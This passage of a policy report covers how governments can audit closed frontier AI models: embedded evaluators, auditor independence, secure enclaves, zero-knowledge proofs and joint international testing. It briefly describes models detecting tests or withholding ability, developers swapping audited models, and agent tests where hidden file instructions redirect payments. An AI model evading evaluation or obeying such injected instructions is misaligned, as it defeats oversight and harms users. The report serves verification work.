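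An evaluator who stays at a company can watch a model during development and later check whether a fix worked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that resident evaluators examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned (pursue the goals their developers intend). It also recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees doing similar work. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would control the text, and the company could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information.

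These terms would be better for outside governments than the ones METR had in August, but the companies may not accept them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen.

The companies' promises also don't directly help foreign governments. Martino Lena points out that Amodei committed Anthropic to resident evaluators only a few days after the company released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. Whatever the reason, a company can admit evaluators it has chosen and still keep out a foreign government's testers.

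Under the voluntary arrangements, resident evaluators answer to their own organisations, within terms agreed with the developer. Hungary wants European governments to have their own people inside the companies. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports on Hungary's plan for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join the work while a model was still being developed or tested. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop development if they judged the model dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments have to take over such initiatives. Amodei had just made similar suggestions about outside experts, and his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation.

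Tanács did not say whom the team would answer to. The obvious candidate is the Commission's AI Office, which could back the team with fines under the AI Act. But the Act may not cover a model before release, and an EU official has no authority to stop work in a San Francisco office. The EU could only threaten to keep the finished model off its market. The team's members might also need American export licences to inspect the technology.

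The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place American government evaluators inside AI companies. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would presumably answer to that regulator. American officials would learn much more about unreleased models and could warn allies of a danger. But the same department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June, so other governments could not count on seeing what the evaluators found.

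### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

A company normally pays for its own financial audit, so the auditor has a reason not to upset its client. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, all frontier developers could contribute to a fund, and a separate body could choose the auditors and pay them from it.

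METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free credits to use OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. The credits covered the cost of the analysis and were not income, but an auditor who had to buy them might have analysed far less.

An auditor that refuses a fee is still not secure, because the company can decline to invite it again. Financial auditors have some protection, because a listed American company that changes its auditor has to announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. If AI developers had the same duty, foreign governments would at least notice when an evaluator lost access soon after a bad finding. A fixed-term contract that the developer could end only for stated reasons would protect the evaluator better.

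Resident evaluators work beside the company's staff every day and may come to share their assumptions. They also have more to lose than visiting auditors, because losing access would end their whole project. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of auditors with less access and more independence. An outside government would do best with both. The auditors could test the released model for faults that the evaluators had reported as repaired, and the evaluators could look inside the company for the cause of any problems the auditors found.

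### The auditor's nationality and what a foreign government may read

METR and Redwood Research are American organisations, so American export law applies to them as it does to OpenAI. Even a skilled and honest auditor might need a licence to send a foreign ministry a full report that contained controlled technical details, and those details could be what the ministry most needs to know. Another directive like the one in June would also cut off any foreign evaluator working inside the company.

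A similar problem arises with Chinese developers, and financial auditing offers a precedent. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock markets if this continued. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

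The American regulator asked to see how the Chinese companies' auditors had worked, rather than to audit the accounts itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A foreign government could ask for a seat on such a body, or for the right to examine an auditor's working papers under supervision. Developers might accept this more readily than an inspection of their weights. But the Chinese authorities gave way when companies risked losing access to the world's largest stock market, and few other governments can make a comparable threat.

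Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, while others might get a summary or a redacted version. Most foreign governments would probably be in the second group unless they negotiated fuller access. The European Commission has more power because it could seek the full report from a developer through an information request under the AI Act. A smaller government could make the full report a condition of a large purchase, or ask the auditor to answer a few written questions about risks specific to its country, such as the model's behaviour in the national language.

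### When other countries relied on the American inspector

In an essay earlier in 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. He cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as an example to follow, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

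Aviation regulators routinely rely on one another. When an American company designs an airliner, the FAA certifies it, and regulators elsewhere generally accept most of its work and check only selected points. This saves each country from repeating years of tests, and flying has become very safe under this system. But the system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. New software on the aircraft could repeatedly push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

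In 2020 the US House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing's employees. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, and so indirectly on Boeing. A government that relies on an AI auditor likewise depends on the developer if the auditor sees only what the developer selects.

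After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China, the EU and many other governments grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The EU's aviation regulator then reviewed the critical systems itself and ran its own test flights. It let the aircraft return in January 2021, about two months after the FAA did. It could do this because it had experienced engineers, an aircraft to test and the legal power to ban the plane from European airspace. For closed AI models, most governments have no comparable experts, no model they can test and no legal power to block its use.

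A government with a small team can still check part of an auditor's work. Suppose that an audit report makes several hundred factual claims and that 10% of them are wrong. If the government rechecks 20 claims chosen at random, the probability that it finds at least one error is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The auditor would have to keep its evidence and have the developer's permission to show it, and the team would have to be able to recognise errors. Rechecking cannot reveal what the auditor never examined, so the government also needs a list of everything the auditor asked for and did not get. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack comes close to providing one. It lists the questions that were out of scope, the model that the investigators could not use and places where OpenAI removed text.

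## Technical ways to inspect a model without taking possession of it

A government that tests a closed model through an API has to send its questions to the developer, which could record them and train later models on the answers. To keep the questions secret, the government could run the test on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Researchers have proposed addressing it with structured access, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. In a trial published in November 2026, Google and several outside organisations used secure hardware to hide the testers' questions from Google and Google's weights from the testers.

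### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. For a government auditing a developer, let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_G the information the government requires from the developer. P_G is what the government wants to keep private, and R_D is what the developer requires from the government. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

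P_D ∩ R_G ≠ ∅ and P_G ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The developer wants to protect its weights, architecture, training data and the details of its safeguards, all of which can help an auditor. The government wants to hide its test questions, which may be classified if they concern weapons or cyberattacks. It also wants to hide its scoring method, because a developer who knew it could tune the model to score well. The developer wants assurance that the testers keep to agreed limits. It does not need the questions themselves, but the simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the testers work, which reveals the questions.

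Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Bucknall and colleagues give Volkswagen as an example of deliberate cheating. Software in some of its cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

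Some developers promise certain customers not to record their queries, but an evaluator may have no way to check this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones.

Auditors who hide their tests from the developer can lose some of its help in finding problems. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give much of that help without seeing the test, by providing more access and information.

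### Structured access through a research interface

Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers and the government sends its analysis there as code. The developer reviews and approves the code, runs it on the model and returns the output. The code can examine the model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues found that this helps more with detecting lies and manipulation than with measuring fairness.

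This needs no special hardware and little extra computing, so a developer could offer it for its largest models. It protects the weights well, but the developer sees the whole test, and the government has to trust the developer that the code ran on the agreed model. As a modest improvement, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the developer give every model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then say exactly which version they had tested, although they would still be relying on the developer to identify it correctly.

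### How secure hardware hides both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make chips that support enclaves. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

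Encrypted memory would not help if the enclave's own software sent the government's questions to the developer, so both sides need to know what software is running. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The chip signs the hashes in a report called an attestation. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, each side can build its own copy and compare its hash with the signed one.

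The code that runs the model may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide parts of it, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the government can approve code it has not fully read.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Brazil wants to test an American developer's closed model with 500 secret questions about attacking power grids. The steps below mostly follow the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), with an added check that the attestation is new.

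1. The developer publishes H(M), the hash of its weights M. Brazil publishes H(T), the hash of its questions and scoring code T. This proves nothing about the model yet, but neither side can now change its file without the other noticing.
2. An enclave starts and creates its own pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation containing the hashes of the enclave's software, its public key and n, a random number that Brazil has just chosen. A valid signature proves that a genuine chip is running the agreed software. Because it includes n, it also proves that nobody is replaying an old attestation.
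3. Each side uses the enclave's public key to encrypt its file, and sends it. Only that enclave can decrypt the files, so an eavesdropper or the owner of the computer learns nothing from them.
4. The enclave calculates the hashes of the files it received, runs the test and works out the score R. Say the model gave usable help with 35 of the 500 questions.
5. The chip signs the result together with everything that produced it:

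   signature = Sign(H(software), H(M), H(T), R, n)

6. Brazil checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones. If they all match, the score came from running Brazil's test on the weights that the developer had fingerprinted. If the developer had loaded a weaker model, H(M) would be different.

The two sides can put the signed result in a public log. Another government could then check the signature without seeing the questions or the weights.

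The score reveals very little about the model. A whole number from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, which is about 9 bits of information, while even a small model with 8 billion weights takes up at least 32 billion bits. Full replies reveal much more, and Brazil can read them only if the developer agrees in advance.

### What trials of secure hardware have measured

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot that the non-profit, which develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, on a five-row sample from a biology dataset. Anthropic could read AISI's test code, and AISI could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Once the model and the data were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External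 Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The pilot showed that a government body and a developer could agree on what an enclave would run, but the model and the dataset were already public, so there were no real secrets to protect.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They rented Amazon enclaves that ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

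| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the difference. Even so, a test of 500 answers of 200 tokens each (100,000 tokens in total) would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6.

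Limited memory was a more serious problem for auditors. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed each weight to 4 bits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A difference in how much text each set-up could handle also contributed to the gap. A government that tested for a dangerous ability this way could underestimate it.

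Google's trial ran on an Nvidia H100, a GPU whose memory the enclave can also protect. Trask and colleagues say this protection takes up less than 5% of computing power, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure themselves. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve owned by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff judged the replies themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The paper gives no scores or running times.

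OpenMined announced the trial in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. "Frontier-class" overstates the model's size, because the whole model ran on one chip with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per weight, it must have had fewer than 40 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would take up 2,000 GB and need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this multi-chip setup as their next step.

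The trial also fell short of the design because the enclave ran some Google code that nobody outside the company had inspected. In principle, that code could have copied the questions. AVERI agreed to let it run because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components was too much work.

According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Standard contracts and pre-approved software would help. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

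### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a developer can produce a valid proof only if it holds secret data that fit the public statement, and that the proof reveals nothing else about those data. In an audit, the secret data are the model's weights, and the public statement might be "the model with this fingerprint gives this answer to this question". These guarantees depend on mathematics, so the government does not have to trust a chip maker.

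The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which serves the same purpose as the hash in the Brazilian example. It then runs the model and expresses each step of the calculation as equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. To show that b is the result of dividing a by c and rounding to the nearest whole number, the developer must find a remainder r such that:

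2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

A developer can prove that it correctly rounded 7 ÷ 2 to a whole number, b, by showing that 16 = 4b + r for some whole number r from 0 to 3. The correct answer, b = 4, gives r = 0. A developer who claimed that b = 3 would need r = 4, which is too large. Running a language model involves billions of such steps, and the developer's software compresses them into one proof that anyone can check much faster than they could repeat the calculation.

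Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also proved that a model's weights came from training on a particular hidden dataset. A government could then ask whether that dataset contained certain material and get a proved answer without seeing the data. They tested this on small image classifiers, at costs starting at $108, and on a simple recommendation system, at costs starting at $10. Checking one proof took about 10 milliseconds. Their method reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against earlier tampering with the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion weights.

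Proofs about a finished model's answers have advanced further. *zkLLM* (2024) could handle models with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, two groups published much faster systems. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) introduces a system of the same name.

| | *zkLLM* | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
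| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5 |
| Weights | 7 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds per inference | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Overhead compared with running the model | Not given | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
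| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The *zkLLM* figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the FlashProve overhead, and the other FlashProve figures come from Solberg's comparison of the two new systems.

An audit needs proofs for only a few thousand queries, so an overhead of 70 times is manageable, though it would be impractical for every query a company answers. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could handle 1,000 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each in roughly two and a half hours. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per passage, which is enough if the answer is a single letter. Sable proves the whole reply, at about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each Sable proof reveals a little about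 the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. A government could use it to check that a hosting company runs the open-weight model it advertises.

Both systems are closer to frontier models in size than in the length of text they can handle. FlashProve's passages are 1,024 tokens long, and Solberg tested Sable on passages of up to 16,384 tokens. The transcripts in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack often ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 61 times the length of Sable's longest test, and part of the work grows with the square of the length, so that part would take about 3,700 times as long. Governments could soon use proofs for short questions about biology or chemistry, but they are a long way from using them for AISI's 32-step cyberattack.

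Another method needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all of the model's intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a few that the checker chooses. This catches a developer who runs a completely different model more reliably than one who alters a few steps. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography, and sampling or secure hardware where speed matters more.

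Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the government's, because the developer runs the test and sees every question. A government can use questions it is willing to discard afterwards, but that is expensive if experts have to write new ones each time, and impossible if the questions are classified.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A signed result or a valid proof applies only to the weights the developer fingerprinted. The developer could still serve customers a different model through the API, or keep a more capable one for its own staff and never fingerprint it.

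To prevent a developer from serving a different model from the one audited, Schnabl and colleagues run the public service in enclaves too. Before answering anyone, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the audit, and it signs each reply so that the user can confirm where it came from. The developer would have to move its whole service onto hardware that supports enclaves, and hash and test every update.

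Random checks would be cheaper. Suppose the developer commits to the model behind every reply, and the government then demands a proof for one reply in 1,000. With an overhead of 70 to 95 times, this would add 7% to 9.5% to the developer's computing costs. If the developer had used another model for 10% of replies, the probability of catching it with 44 proofs would be:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

The government would have to pick the replies it checks from those sent to ordinary customers, because a developer could easily use the right model for every query from a government account. Customers would therefore have to agree to the checks, or at least to letting an auditor see that a reply existed.

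The model a developer can prove things about may also differ slightly from its usual model. Proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on rounded decimals. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 produced the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, but would lose some quality.

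### Whether the test was a good one

Cryptography cannot show that a test measures the right thing. A model that can detect a test on an ordinary server can also detect it in an enclave. If Brazil's 500 questions were too easy, or if the model refused questions it could have answered, the chip would still sign the misleading score. The two sides should therefore specify in their agreement whether M is the version with its safeguards or the helpful-only version.

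Secret questions also make it harder for anyone else to judge the test. A country that reads Brazil's result in the public log can be sure that the model gave usable help with 35 of the 500 questions, but not that the questions were good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to assess evaluators, and more openness about tests on less sensitive subjects.

The trials so far have also used fixed sets of questions, which are only part of an audit. Skilled testers adapt each attempt to the model's previous replies. An enclave could support that in principle, but both sides must approve each new piece of code, and the government learns more about the model from every reply that leaves the enclave.

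### Whether the chip can be trusted

The case for enclaves depends on the company running the computer and the chipmaker not working together against the user. In Google's trial, Singapore's institute relied on three American companies. Google owned the model being tested and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Intel and Nvidia made the chips. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement required more trust in Google, and plan to revisit it.

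The assumption is even weaker if all the companies answer to one government, which could order them to cooperate. Nothing in the trials suggests that this has happened. But a government with classified questions, for example about weaknesses in its own defences, would have to consider the risk before loading them onto an American chip. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about its weights.

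Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's behaviour or by manipulating its memory. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia does not claim that the H100 is secure against sophisticated physical attacks, so the location of the computer matters. In Trask and colleagues' design, the side that hosts the enclave gets no extra power except to switch it off, but it does have physical access to the machine. A developer may not want its weights on a computer in a foreign ministry, and sending them there could require an American export licence.

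Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers would make the result harder to forge, but it would also make the model's weights and the test questions easier to steal. Suppose that each manufacturer's enclave has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. Forging the result without detection would require breaking both, which has a probability of 0.25%. Stealing the weights or the questions would require breaking only one, and the probability of that rises from 5% with one chip to almost 10% with two. Schnabl and colleagues note the same trade-off. Two chips are better than one for questions that would do little harm if they leaked. A government with highly classified questions would do better to use one chip that it has examined closely, or to save those questions for open-weight models that it can run on its own computers.

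## Joint testing by governments and proposals for a shared inspection body

Few governments have enough specialists to test frontier models alone, so some test together. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 and has published three joint tests. Membership does not give a government the right to examine any company's model. In autumn 2026 several leaders called for stronger measures, including a board that would evaluate models before release, but none of their proposals yet lets an inspector into a company without its consent.

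### The network and its three exercises

The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an institute or office that tests AI, such as AISI or CAISI. The group was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations.

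| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Open-weight models from Mistral and Google | Safeguards in ten languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia; the UK for cybersecurity | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
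| July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed, for fraud and data leaks | Agents handling fraud and private data in nine languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Singapore and the UK, with further runs by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU | Automated scorers disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks |

The second exercise shows how the members divide the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new ones. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them on both models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and had a third model evaluate the replies. Native speakers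 at the institutes then checked those evaluations and had the final say where they disagreed.

In every language, the share of acceptable replies was within about 10% to 15% of the English figure. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite, so an automated judge that looks for a flat "no" could misread their replies. An English-language test would miss all of this, so a government whose citizens speak one of these languages has good reason to contribute to joint tests.

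The figures are rough because most languages had one run and few reviewers. It is also unclear which Mistral model Singapore tested. Vij and colleagues call it Mistral Large and say both models have 20 to 30 billion weights, but the open-weight Mistral Large has 123 billion. Another institute would have to ask which model was tested before it could repeat the exercise.

The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks and 79 tasks on leaks of sensitive information. Some requests were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it obeyed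 or refused the whole task. In a third group of leak tasks, the request was innocent but risky, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

Automated scoring was the weak point. Suppose that an agent behaves unsafely in 10% of tasks and that the scorer gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, whether the agent was safe or not. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour is then:

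0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

If the scorer is wrong 41% of the time, the measured rate is about 43%, mostly because of the scorer's errors. The real disagreement may have been larger than the exercise found, because human reviewers could see the automated verdicts while making their own. One of the two scoring models also officially supports only English.

The network appears to have published no exercise since. Pairs of members have tested together on a smaller scale, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes how Singapore and South Korea followed up on the third exercise by testing whether agents leak data during routine work.

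In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed the network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to use the same scoring rules for every model but to adapt the prompts if they want to know the most a model can do, and to check a sample of automated scores against human judgements. This is sound advice for a new institute running ready-made tests. But the document excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of safeguards, agents, how a model tends to behave, and whether a model makes a person better at a dangerous task. An outside government needs most of these to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

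### Who designs a test and who runs it

When Kenya joined the third exercise, its institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. Singapore ran the tasks, supplied the scoring instructions and led the analysis. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what a test measures and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and access to models. Whoever has infrastructure authority can determine whether the test happens again. Within design authority, they also distinguish contributing tasks to someone else's test from setting its rules.

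They applied the distinction to 12 African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers classified each project separately and then resolved their disagreements.

| Project | What it assessed | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the resources | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second joint exercise | Safeguards in Kiswahili | Others | Others | None documented |
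| Third joint exercise | Fraud and data leaks | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical answers | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Fetal scans from five African countries | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks across 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
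| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Qhala | OpenAI's HealthBench medical test | African team | None needed | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in universities | African team | None needed | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African team | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African team | African team | High |
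| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four cases extractive collaboration, because African participants supplied data, labour or tasks for tests that others controlled. They call the next five dependent innovation and the last three constrained independence. In their sample, teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly because they define independence to include the ability to run and repeat a test.

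Their classification of resources is also open to question. Their stated rule is that an evaluator using free credits from a technology company has partial control of its resources, and they apply it to Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft's credits. But Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench also used company credits, and they list those projects' resources as belonging to others. Other features may explain some of the difference. For instance, OpenAI supplied both credits and models to Uhura, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked there. If all three projects moved to partial control, the largest group would be constrained independence, with six projects, though that is still only partial independence.

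Money for hardware explains less of the pattern than one might expect, since the Barcelona team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card and Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. The African hospitals in the Barcelona study contributed scans and had credited co-authors, but had no documented part in the design or analysis. The projects mainly lacked lasting support. All 12 relied on resources that would run out, and IrokoBench pieced together five short-term sources. None documented access to a closed model's internals or to any model before release, so even the two most independent teams were far from being able to audit a frontier model.

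To see whether the problem was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each of the network's exercises. This gave 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the United States did not join. Seven are blank because the pilot's report names only the three members that led it.

| Institutes | Led and ran models | Ran models without leading | Known role, but no documented model runs |
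|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | All three exercises | None | None |
| United States | Pilot | None | Second exercise |
| Japan | Second exercise | None | Third exercise |
| Australia | None | Second and third exercises | None |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | None | Third exercise | Second exercise |
| Canada, Kenya | None | None | Second and third exercises |

In all eight cases where an institute led, it also ran models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada is rich and has a strong AI research community, so national income alone cannot explain this. However, four institutes that did not lead contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and all but Kenya's also ran models.

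In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories of risk. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice these failures had the least control over the scoring, but they do not claim that this caused the failures. The second exercise suggests another explanation, that language models are worse judges in some languages regardless of who runs the tests. Its automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests. Local control would make the errors easier to find and correct, but would not prevent them.

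The evidence comes from published documents, which may not mention every institute that ran models. They also don't establish whether Canada and Kenya chose to specialise in languages or had no other option. Running everything on one platform makes the results easier to compare, so a coordinator might reasonably choose this arrangement even if the participants were equals. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle some of these questions.

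Under one proposal, every participant would lead at least one part of a joint test, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models on written terms lasting several years. Participants would also be free to publish separately and keep using the tests. Much of this is already possible for open-weight models. The prompts from the second exercise are public, so Kenya could rent a few chips and repeat much of it without asking Singapore. To test closed models independently, a participant needs an agreement with the developer, and the network has no such agreement to share.

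### The bodies that leaders proposed in 2026

On 21 September, during the week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Bello counted 29 countries by late October.

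The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified evaluators "sufficient access". It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

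It gives nobody a right of access. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies that nobody has the authority to enforce, and "sufficient" could mean anything from an API account to the weights. There is also no common capability threshold yet. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define levels of risk by what a model can do, but Bello notes that each company sets its own levels. CeSIA, a French non-profit that she cites, objects that "a safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor".

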